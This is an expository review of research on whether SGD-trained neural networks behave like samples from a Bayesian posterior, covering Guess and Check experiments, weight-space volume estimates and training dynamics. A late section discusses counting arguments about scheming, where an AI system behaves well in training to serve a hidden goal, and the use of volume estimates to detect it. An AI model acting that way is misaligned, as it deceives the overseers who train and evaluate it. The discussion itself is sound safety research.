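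A hundred ordinary test images may also be too coarse a test of what a network has learned. The small Transformers that learned to judge strings of brackets agreed almost perfectly on familiar strings but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. Many of them would count as nearly the same function by the definition used here. Training and the posterior could therefore agree on test images that resemble the training data but differ on other inputs.

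The Gaussian process approximation is another source of doubt. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay near the infinite-width limit, and Gaussian processes predict the prior of finite networks well. But they note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who sampled from finite networks directly, found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian networks. All the tasks had two classes, and the posterior's error was below 6% on each, so the close match might not hold on harder problems with many classes.

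### The debate over "kind of Bayesian"

The results reached a wider audience through a blog post by Mingard, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, and a forum post by his co-author Joar Skalse, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. Part of the debate that followed was about the word "Bayesian". Skalse meant that SGD finds functions with probability roughly proportional to their volume. Some readers had expected a claim about how a network reasons, which the experiments don't address.

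Skalse conceded that the label could mislead, because the correspondence depends on how the weights are initialized. If every run started with all weights at zero, the final weights would not be distributed like a posterior with a Gaussian prior over weights. Only the random starting weights play the role of the prior in training, so the comparison makes sense only when their distribution is similar to the prior.

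Critics also pointed out that SGD usually stops at the edge of the region of perfect fits, whereas random sampling covers the whole region. Defenders replied that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for instance, the outermost 1% of the radius contains more than 99.99% of the volume. This makes stopping at the edge less of a problem, but SGD might still reach some parts of the edge far more often than others.

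Skalse added that further training had made little difference. In Mingard and colleagues' data, training with Adam for another 64 passes after the first perfect fit lowered test error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the probabilities of the functions it found closer to the posterior. One commenter had predicted that longer training would instead favor functions that random sampling rarely finds. The experiment is evidence against that prediction for 64 passes on digits, but the predicted effect could appear in much longer runs.

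Rohin Shah found the paper persuasive overall but argued that SGD can't literally be equivalent to random sampling. Trained networks show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, and Shah expected that random sampling would not. Mingard, Rees and colleagues note that Gaussian processes also show double descent, which may weaken this objection.

Functions with large volumes tend to be simple, but many simple functions have small volumes. In the comments on *Why Neural Networks Generalise*, Skalse gave the identity function as an example. A standard network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples alone will not reliably copy even ones. Another commenter objected that complexity measures for strings of labels ignore distances between inputs, which matter for images and other continuous data. Skalse replied that estimating probabilities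 by sampling requires discrete functions, and that different complexity measures usually give similar rankings.

The most substantial disagreement was about feature learning. In *parsing chris mingard on neural networks*, a critic argued that an infinitely wide Bayesian network can't develop new internal features, such as a unit that detects cars, while SGD-trained networks clearly do. Mingard answered with a thought experiment in which one draws the early layers at random, freezes them, draws the last layer at random, and keeps the network only if it fits the data. Over many attempts, this gives the same posterior as drawing all the layers together. Mingard concluded that learned features let a smaller network fit the data but don't by themselves improve generalization.

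The thought experiment is correct for random sampling, but it applies to SGD only if SGD samples functions by volume, which is the point in dispute. As the critic replied, the features SGD learns may be distributed quite differently from those in random networks that happen to fit the data. Experiments on wide networks and easy images can't settle this, because good performance there requires little feature learning.

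Other participants took intermediate positions. One reviewer thought it was basically accurate to model training as a draw from the initialization distribution, conditioned on reaching an optimum. Another called random search a good first approximation, but was unsure how much the remaining differences matter and suggested they might grow with more training.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) judges the claim that training samples from the posterior to be likely false for real networks, though useful as a starting point. Langevin sampling would satisfy the claim in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. SGD would also need to run too long, and its distribution differs from the posterior at small scales in weight space. This criticism is about weights, but Mingard and colleagues compare functions.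 Many weight settings give the same test labels, so a small-scale mismatch in weight space could disappear when only the labels are compared.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) extends the comparison to attention, the mechanism Transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence. It develops a Bayesian theory of how a network learns to copy information from one position to another, and finds that the theory agrees with networks trained by Adam. The agreement depends on discarding runs that got stuck at poor minima.

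The reason is the order of two limits. In the theory, a noisy sampler runs forever before the noise is reduced to zero, so it always has time to escape from a poor minimum. Noiseless training removes the noise first, so a run that gets stuck stays there. Once the stuck runs are excluded, the theory describes the rest, but it can't predict how often training succeeds. Mingard and colleagues also discarded failed runs. This doesn't bias their comparison, because their posterior includes only functions that fit the training data perfectly, but it leaves open how often training fails.

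## Experiments that replace training with random guessing

Mingard and colleagues mostly compared SGD with a Gaussian process, because drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images would take far too long. This procedure, called Guess and Check, is feasible with a few dozen images. It samples a finite network's posterior without an infinite-width approximation. It uses no gradients, so any difference between its networks and SGD's must come from training. On very small training sets, SGD generalizes much better than Guess and Check. With several hundred images, the difference is smaller but remains.

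### Why guessing draws from a posterior, and what it costs

Let $q$ be the prior probability that random weights fit all the training data, and let $A$ be any set of weights that fit. Guess and Check ends in $A$ on guess number $k$ if the first $k-1$ guesses fail and the next one lands in $A$. Adding the probabilities of these cases gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^{k-1}P(A)=\frac{P(A)}{q}.$$

This is the prior probability of $A$ divided by the marginal likelihood, so it equals the posterior probability of $A$ under the all-or-nothing likelihood. Each successful search therefore gives one independent posterior sample.

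If randomly drawn weights fit the training set with probability $q$, finding a fit takes $1/q$ guesses on average, or 100 if $q=0.01$. This probability falls as the training set grows. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) uses coin flips as a baseline. A function that labels two classes at random fits $n$ examples with probability $1/2^n$, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes and 30 examples, the chance would be one in $10^{30}$.

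How far a real network departs from this baseline depends on how well the guessed networks generalize. If $q_n$ is the probability of fitting the first $n$ examples, then

$$\frac{q_{n+1}}{q_n}=P(\text{example } n+1 \text{ correct}\mid \text{first } n \text{ correct}).$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a network found by guessing gets the next example right. At 83% accuracy, each new example raises the expected number of guesses by about a fifth. A hundred more examples at that accuracy would multiply it by about 100 million.

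If the labels come from a function with prior probability $p$, random guessing needs at most $1/p$ tries on average, because that function always fits. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain how earlier theorists used this limit to guarantee generalization. Trying about $1/p$ hypotheses is like choosing from a list of that length, and the number of examples needed to choose well grows only with $\ln(1/p)$. That logarithm is about 14 when $p$ is one in a million and 28 when it is one in a trillion. Guessing can therefore generalize from few examples if the true function occupies a large volume of weight space, even in a network with far more weights than data.

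### The dispute over a handful of images

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used Guess and Check to challenge the usual explanation of why networks generalize, which is that SGD has an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions more than others even when their training loss is the same. They proposed the volume hypothesis instead. If solutions that generalize well occupy most of the volume among the weights that fit the training data, then a method with no preference between solutions will usually find one.

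Their network was a version of LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. They trained it on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and each guess drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. In the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang notes that this network can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. So bad solutions exist, but guessing rarely found them. The guessed networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD.

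For larger training sets, the researchers replaced guessing with two other searches that use no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random points near the best solution so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD. The researchers concede in the slides that this isn't direct support for the volume hypothesis. Neither search samples solutions in proportion to their volume.

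Chiang and colleagues found that SGD and guessing matched when they compared only networks within the same band of training loss, measured after rescaling each network's weights to a standard size. According to the slides, SGD would look much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have higher losses. A low loss after rescaling roughly means that the network separates the classes by a wide margin, so the restriction removes one of the main ways SGD's solutions differ from typical posterior samples.

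Peleg and Hein found that even the match within bands depended on a poor choice of starting weights. When weights start between −1 and 1, the network's outputs are very large. By the time SGD gets every training label right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish, so training stalls with some images only just on the correct side of the boundary. Guessing isn't affected, because multiplying a whole layer of a ReLU network by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

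Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 networks from 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, the standard method of scaling each layer's starting weights to its size, SGD rose to 96.3% and guessing hardly changed. SGD then made fewer than a quarter as many errors as guessing.

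Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random guessing. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but further training improved almost all of them, and they reached about the same losses and accuracies as ordinary SGD runs. Training in this setting therefore does not usually end at a typical posterior sample.

This seems to conflict with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found on digits. One difference is that Mingard and colleagues stopped each run at its first perfect fit, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, which gave the margins time to grow. But the stopping point can't be the whole explanation, because after a single pass, Peleg and Hein's SGD networks had normalized losses similar to those of guessed networks, yet were still more accurate than guessed networks with the same loss. The studies also used different amounts of data.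 Peleg and Hein trained on 16 images, and Mingard and colleagues trained on 10,000.

The choice of posterior also matters. Under the all-or-nothing likelihood, a network that barely gets an image right counts as much as one that gets it right by a wide margin. A log-probability likelihood gives more weight to confident correct answers, so its posterior could contain more of the wide-margin networks that SGD finds. The experiment shows that SGD doesn't sample the all-or-nothing posterior for this network and these data, but SGD might still sample a different one.

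### Width and depth

Changing the size of the network helps separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimizer. If the results of guessing and SGD change in the same way, the architecture is probably responsible. If only the results of SGD change, training is the cause. Peleg and Hein applied this test to a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet (an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers).

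SGD performed better with wider networks in every comparison, while guessing performed almost the same. The probability that a random network fits the training data also stayed the same. As networks got wider, those trained with SGD gained larger margins, but the margins of random networks increased only slightly. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore comes from training.

Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing does improve with width. Peleg and Hein attribute the disagreement to how each paper normalized the loss. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of the sizes of its layers, which isn't comparable between narrow and wide networks. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, the trend among networks with similar loss reversed. Because a trend that depends on the normalization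 is weak evidence either way, Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

Extra depth made guessing perform worse, while SGD performed the same or worse. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks often do well with plenty of data, and guessing takes too much compute to test at that scale.

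Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved contrasting results about width and depth for a simpler model called matrix factorization. The task is to recover an unknown matrix $W^*$ from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model multiplies $d$ weight matrices together, with an activation function $\sigma$ between them:

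$$W=W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)\cdots).$$

The depth is $d$, and the width $k$ is the size of the inner matrices. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit. What makes recovery possible is that $W^*$ has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

has rank one because its second row is twice its first. Anyone who knows the other three entries and the rank can work out that the last entry is 0.8.

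Guess and Check here draws weights until the training loss falls below a fixed threshold. By the width theorem, the posterior probability of a low error on new measurements approaches its prior probability as the network width $k$ grows without limit. Guessing then does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The theorem requires independent weights with a symmetric distribution around zero, scaled to the width. It also requires an antisymmetric activation ($\sigma(-a)=-\sigma(a)$), such as linear or tanh but not ReLU.

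In a very wide factorization, the entries of $W$ become independent Gaussian variables, so the three known entries in the example would give no information about the fourth. Gradient descent from very small starting weights has been proven to recover low-rank matrices in at least one case, a two-layer linear model with suitable measurements. In that setting, training provably beats posterior sampling.

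Depth has the opposite effect. Each multiplication by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. After many multiplications, one direction dominates the product, so almost all the prior probability lies near rank-one matrices. In the example, a rank-one matrix with the three known entries must have 0.8 as its fourth. By the theorem, the chance of a generalization error above a constant multiple of the training threshold falls in proportion to $1/d$.

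This result requires stricter conditions. The activation must be linear, the target must have rank one and norm one, and the prior must be Gaussian with the product of the matrices rescaled to norm one. The measurements must also approximately preserve the norm of every low-rank matrix. Measuring only three of a matrix's four entries would fail this last condition, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is the fourth would measure as zero.

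Alexander and colleagues saw both trends in experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements, including with an activation that the theorems don't cover. Gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth, though less well with that activation. The constants in the theorems are unknown, so the results may apply only to very wide or very deep models. The width theorem also fixes the training threshold in advance, which leaves open whether guessing could do well at any given width with a small enough threshold.

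Neither theorem transfers directly to image classifiers. A very wide image classifier also has a Gaussian process prior, but its outputs for similar images are correlated, so a training label gives information about similar test images. In the matrix problem, the measured and unmeasured directions are independent under the wide prior. The depth result also depends on the target, because a prior concentrated near rank one is ideal for a rank-one matrix but would be a poor choice for a high-rank one.

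### Measuring volume without lucky guesses

With hundreds of training images, guessing weights at random until a network fits them all would take too long. Density-of-states methods estimate the volumes in weight space instead. In physics, the density of states is the number of configurations a system has at each energy. Here it is $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Among the settings with perfect training accuracy, the most common value of $Q$ is the test accuracy that Guess and Check would typically give.

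Counting the settings one by one is hopeless even for a tiny network. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, consider 100 weights that can each be −1 or 1. There are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ settings, and checking one per nanosecond would take more than $10^{13}$ years. They and others use the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that learns the counts as it goes:

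1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair $(A,Q)$, start an empty tally of visits, and choose a factor $f$, usually 2.718.
2. Propose a small random change to the current weights, such as reversing the signs of a few of them, and compute the new pair $(A',Q')$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by $f$ and add one to its tally.
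5. When the tallies are roughly equal, clear them, replace $f$ with its square root and continue. Stop when $f$ is extremely close to 1.

Suppose a million settings have one pair of accuracies and only 100 have another. An ordinary random walk would spend 10,000 times as long at the common pair. If the estimates are correct, the acceptance rule accepts only one in 10,000 proposed moves from the rare pair to the common one, so the walk visits both equally often. If the estimate for a pair is too low, the walk goes there too often, and every visit raises the estimate. Reducing $f$ makes these corrections smaller.

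Mele and colleagues measured only training error. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, also measured test accuracy, using very small networks that classified dots from two interlocking spirals. The comparison with ordinary training used 40 training dots and networks with at most 258 weights. Networks typical of the weight-space volume at a given training loss classified 83% to 87% of new dots correctly, while networks trained with Adam to the same loss classified 71% to 78% correctly. The perfect fits with the most volume were more accurate in deeper networks and less accurate in wider ones, as in the theorems about matrices.

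Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used simulation methods from molecular physics to extend the approach to four tasks. They use "entropy" for the logarithm of volume. At low training loss, the networks with the highest entropy usually generalized at least as well as those trained with SGD. In the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, they add that the advantage is larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappears once the network is wide enough. This limitation is important because practical networks tend to be wide.

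*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies the same idea to grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted the training data. It proposes that gradient methods trap the weights in a poor solution, as rapid cooling traps a liquid in a disordered glass, and that the network then takes a long time to reach the larger volume of good solutions.

These results support the volume hypothesis, since good solutions occupy most of the volume. But they are evidence against SGD sampling solutions by volume. If it did, its networks would score about as well as the typical solution, and here they score worse. Peleg and Hein found the opposite, with SGD's networks scoring better than the typical solution.

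### From 30 images to 600

Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues had used much more data. Pakman and colleagues therefore ran the Wang–Landau algorithm with 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Every weight was −1 or 1. The base network had 75,958 weights, and they also tried a deeper network and one with twice as many units in its hidden layer. The longest estimate took 645 hours.

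For the base network on MNIST, random solutions scored 28.5% with 30 images, and SGD scored 55.9%. With 600 images, random solutions scored 75.0% and SGD scored 81.7%, so SGD's lead fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. The table shows SGD's lead in every case.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
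| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead shrank sharply in all six cases between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank in three cases and grew slightly in the other three. The increases are much smaller than the variation between SGD runs, so they may be due to chance, but the data don't show a steady decline toward zero. At 600 images, SGD was still ahead by about 7 to 12 points.

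Full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons and was at most 1.4 points behind in the other two. With the base network and 600 MNIST images, it reached 88.5%. The advantage over guessing therefore doesn't depend on gradient noise and must come from following the gradient, the starting point, or both.

A lead in percentage points can also shrink because both methods are approaching 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the base network's random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST, but lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks therefore depends partly on how it is measured.

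Pakman and colleagues also found that networks that fit the training set perfectly become more alike in test accuracy as that set grows. They can still compute different functions, because two networks with 75% accuracy can be wrong about different images. Equal accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for SGD to match the posterior. Mingard and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing the probabilities of individual functions.

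The binary weights are another limitation. They turn measuring volume into a counting problem, but ordinary networks have continuous weights, and gradient descent can't move directly between −1 and 1. The training runs used BinaryConnect, which updates continuous weights and uses their signs to make predictions. Pakman and colleagues present their work as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of large-scale training.

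The studies still disagree about how the size of the network affects random solutions:

| Study | Setting | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Spirals, 40 dots | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Two image classes, up to 32 images | Mostly unchanged | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Fall to chance | Become perfect |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten image classes, binary weights | Usually slightly better | Mixed |

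Whether good solutions fill most of the volume of a wide or deep architecture thus depends on the task, the prior and the range of sizes.

### The volume around one trained network

These methods are impractical for larger networks, but one can still estimate the volume near a particular solution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's original predictions exceeds a set limit. If $r(u)$ is the distance to this limit in direction $u$, the volume of the region within the limit in $n$ dimensions is proportional to the average of $r(u)^n$ over all directions.

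That average is very hard to estimate for a network with millions of weights. With a million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about $10^{4321}$ times as much to the volume. Random sampling almost always misses the directions in which the region extends furthest, so a simple estimate is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from directions in which the loss is flatter, using information that the Adam optimizer already stores, and then correct for the uneven sampling. Their estimate is still probably too low.

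When the prior is the initialization distribution, the region's volume is the probability that a random initialization lands in it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or roughly 12 powers of ten per weight. Many other regions would also give a good language model, including equivalent copies created by permuting hidden units. But a layer of 1,000 units has only about $10^{2568}$ permutations, so counting these copies would barely change the exponent.

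Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which was also trained to make mistakes on a separate set of images. Both had low training loss, but the poisoned network generalized worse. It had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when the two networks' performance on new images also began to diverge sharply. This is evidence that solutions that generalize badly occupy less volume. It doesn't show that SGD avoids them for that reason, because the two networks had different training objectives.

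Scherlis and Belrose doubt that SGD samples the posterior exactly, but they consider a weaker claim reasonable: the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's total prior volume, even if SGD spreads its end points unevenly within it. This could still be false if training carries more starting points to some regions than their volume would suggest. They propose measuring the volume of starting weights that training carries to a given final behavior. That volume is almost exactly SGD's probability of producing the behavior, so comparing it with the volume of the final region would test the claim directly.

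Comparing the volumes of solutions makes sense only for networks trained on the same data. Each new example rules out some perfect fits and never adds any, so their total volume can only shrink as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues relate the narrowing they observed to *Sharp minima can generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), which studies how the volume of low-loss regions depends on the amount of data. A network trained on more data can generalize better even if its solution occupies a smaller region, so a small volume doesn't by itself mean a solution is bad.

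### Volume and counting arguments about goals

Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect hidden behavior such as scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. According to a counting argument for expecting scheming, training will probably produce an unintended goal, because many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training and only a few of them are intended.

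In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Since trained networks usually do generalize, Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities as if they were equally likely is a poor guide to what training produces.

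Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended a version of the counting argument, replied that the argument should count weight settings, or use a count weighted by simplicity, rather than count functions. Counting weight settings makes good generalization unsurprising, because a single simple function can occupy more volume in weight space than a vast number of complex ones. The question is then which goals occupy the most volume among networks that behave well in training.

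The guessing experiments don't answer that question. They sort networks by accuracy on test images similar to the training images, but networks with different goals could behave identically on familiar inputs. An argument from volume also requires SGD to find solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, which it clearly didn't on 16 images of digits. Even if it did, the result would depend on the goals themselves. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the target function as well as the training set. A prior that favors simple functions would favor the intended goal only if networks can represent that goal more simply than the alternatives.

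## Observations of single training runs

Researchers have to follow a training run over time to find out whether it visits many different solutions. Guess and Check and density-of-states methods only measure where solutions lie. In image classifiers, a run usually settles into one region of weight space early. The weights keep moving afterwards, but predictions vary much less within a run than between separate runs.

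### Predictions along one run

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one training run with networks trained from different random starts. They did this for three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Checkpoints from one run had similar weights and gave most images the same labels, while networks from different random starts had nearly perpendicular weights and disagreed about far more images. If gradient noise carried a run freely among all the solutions, two late checkpoints taken far enough apart would differ as much as two networks from different random starts.

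The difference also appeared on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then showed them photographs of house numbers and measured how much their predictions differed, on a scale where zero means complete agreement. Networks from independent runs scored 0.384, and networks from different points along one run scored 0.153. The researchers also fitted Gaussian distributions to the recent weights of a run, a common way to approximate a posterior. Networks sampled from these distributions varied even less, scoring at most 0.087.

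Fort and colleagues halved the learning rate every ten passes through the data in the two smaller networks, which limited how much these runs could explore. Another of their experiments gave more opportunity to explore by using a sampler that repeatedly raises the learning rate to leave one region and then lowers it to sample another. Even so, solutions from three cycles of one run were less diverse than solutions from separate runs.

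Fort and colleagues also varied the initialization and the data order separately. Both added variety, but initialization added more. Data order's effect grew with the learning rate. In the bracket-judging Transformers and the language model with 300 million weights, the two sources had similar effects, so their relative importance probably depends on the network and its settings.

### How early a run commits to a region

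In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked how far into training the order of the data can still change the region in which a run ends. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different batches and different random alterations to the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final weight settings. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends. They counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points.

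When they made the copies at the very start, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small digit classifier. Copies made slightly later were connected:

| Network and data | Share of training before copies connect | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
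| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |

The networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, still had a lot to learn when the region became fixed. Copies made later in training also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 networks, gave every copy a full-length training run, and got the same results.

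Earlier researchers had found curved paths of low loss between networks from different random starts, so a barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't prove that they lie in separate basins. Fort and colleagues followed one such path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions changed. So in principle a run could reach very different solutions without crossing a barrier, but the runs they observed did not travel that far.

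Two networks joined by a straight path of low error do not necessarily compute the same function. When Frankle and colleagues split ResNet-20 after 3% of training, the copies ended more than half as far apart as the distance a whole run covers. Copies connected by such a path also disagreed on about as many images as unconnected copies did. Early training therefore determines the region a network ends in, but not all of the function it computes. This is compatible with the similar predictions that Fort and colleagues saw along one run, because the connected copies of ResNet-20 trained separately for the remaining 97% of the steps. In a preliminary study of digit classifiers that share a checkpoint, *Flat oceans* (2026) uses separate measures for the loss and the functions along the line between networks.

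A line of low error between two solutions may still contain a barrier in curvature. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the splitting experiment and measured curvature along the low-loss lines. Curvature barriers still appeared between runs that had split too late to have a loss barrier between them. Noise tends to move weights toward the parts of a path with lower curvature, so these barriers can help keep a run where it is.

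Even without gradient noise, small differences in the weights early in training can make it unpredictable which region a network reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on identical batches after slightly changing one copy. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough for the copies to end up in regions separated by a loss barrier. This sensitivity faded rapidly as training went on, although larger changes could still separate the copies later.

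This sensitivity doesn't show whether end points are distributed like a posterior. A coin toss also depends on tiny details of the throw, but heads and tails still have stable probabilities. The experiments show that a single run rarely leaves the region of weight space it reaches early in training, so any match with the posterior has to come mostly from variation between runs.

### Movement after performance levels off

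The weights keep changing after performance stops improving. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) described networks whose weights continued to diffuse along the bottom of the loss surface when the loss was almost zero. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) found that weights spread faster than an ordinary random walk early in training and more slowly later.

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, researchers trained five already-trained ImageNet classifiers for ten more passes through the data. Step length stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the weights where this extra training began kept growing as a power of the number of steps. The power is 1 for an ordinary random walk, and the slow-diffusion model of Hennick and De Baerdemacker predicts a smaller one.

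Such movement can look like exploration without being random. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) tested this by comparing the total distance each weight travelled with its net displacement. A weight that wanders at random travels a long way but ends up fairly close to where it began. The study found no such weights, and the two quantities were roughly proportional, as expected from steady drift.

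The likely reason is that the log-probability loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so its low-loss regions extend outward from the origin. If a two-class network scores the correct class 4 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.018. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles this margin and cuts the loss to about 0.0003, but every image keeps the same label. The weights can therefore move far without changing the classification rule.

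### What lowering the learning rate does

Recent work on language models often pictures the loss surface as a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a toy model with one weight $x$ across the valley and another, $y$, along it:

$$\ell(x,y)=c(y)+\tfrac12 a(y)x^2.$$

The first term is the loss on the valley floor, and the second is the extra loss from being above it. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the small-batch gradient across the valley. The stationary variance near a minimum, derived earlier for small steps, gives $x$ a variance of $\eta s^2/(2a)$, so the average extra loss is

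$$\frac{a}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta s^2}{2a}=\frac{\eta s^2}{4}.$$

Lowering the learning rate by a factor of ten therefore removes nine tenths of the extra loss, however steep the valley is, while the weights stay in the same part of the river.

Language models show the same pattern. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) measured the loss on the straight line between two checkpoints. If the learning rate was constant between the checkpoints, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. If the rate was falling, the loss decreased smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) likewise attributes the sudden improvement at the end of training to progress that the oscillations had hidden. Much of the sideways movement also seems unnecessary. *Through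 the River* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which removing the steep directions from the updates didn't harm learning.

The decay phase still changes what a model predicts. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* proposes that the steep sides of the loss valley come from words that the preceding text leaves uncertain. A simple model of word pairs learned the predictable words at a constant learning rate, and its predictions for the uncertain ones improved during the decay phase.

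Learning rate decay reduces random exploration more than it reduces downhill progress. On a constant slope, each step makes progress proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, while random movement adds squared distance proportional to $\eta^2$. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the run makes half as much progress over that period as it would at the original rate, but random movement adds only a third as much squared distance.

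Learning rate decay can also make the weights less spread out than the posterior. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 would eventually reduce SGD's variance in the flat direction to a tenth of the posterior's. A run that ends with a learning rate near zero may therefore stop closer to the valley floor than a typical posterior sample.

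### Removing the gradient noise

For much of the 2010s, many researchers thought gradient noise was an important reason neural networks generalize. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, tested whether the shape of the noise matters. Their network had 1,320 weights and learned from 500 images to tell aeroplanes from cars. They compared ordinary SGD, full-batch descent, and full-batch descent with artificial noise. The artificial noise had the same variance for each weight as small-batch noise, but was uncorrelated between weights.

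Each method ran 50 times from random starts for about 80,000 steps, and noiseless descent then brought the weights to rest. Zhang and colleagues measured the width of each solution by its entropy per weight,

$$s=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\ln\lambda_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures. SGD found wider solutions on average than either alternative. Among SGD's solutions, all of which fitted the training images perfectly, the wider ones tended to make fewer errors on 2,000 new images.

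The result agrees with Xie and colleagues' prediction that small-batch noise favors flat regions more strongly than Langevin noise does. However, the width measurements are uncertain. About 10% of the curvatures were slightly negative, so some of the end points may not have been minima. Zhang and colleagues dropped every curvature below the absolute value of the most negative one. This removed the flattest directions, which can contribute a great deal to the volume.

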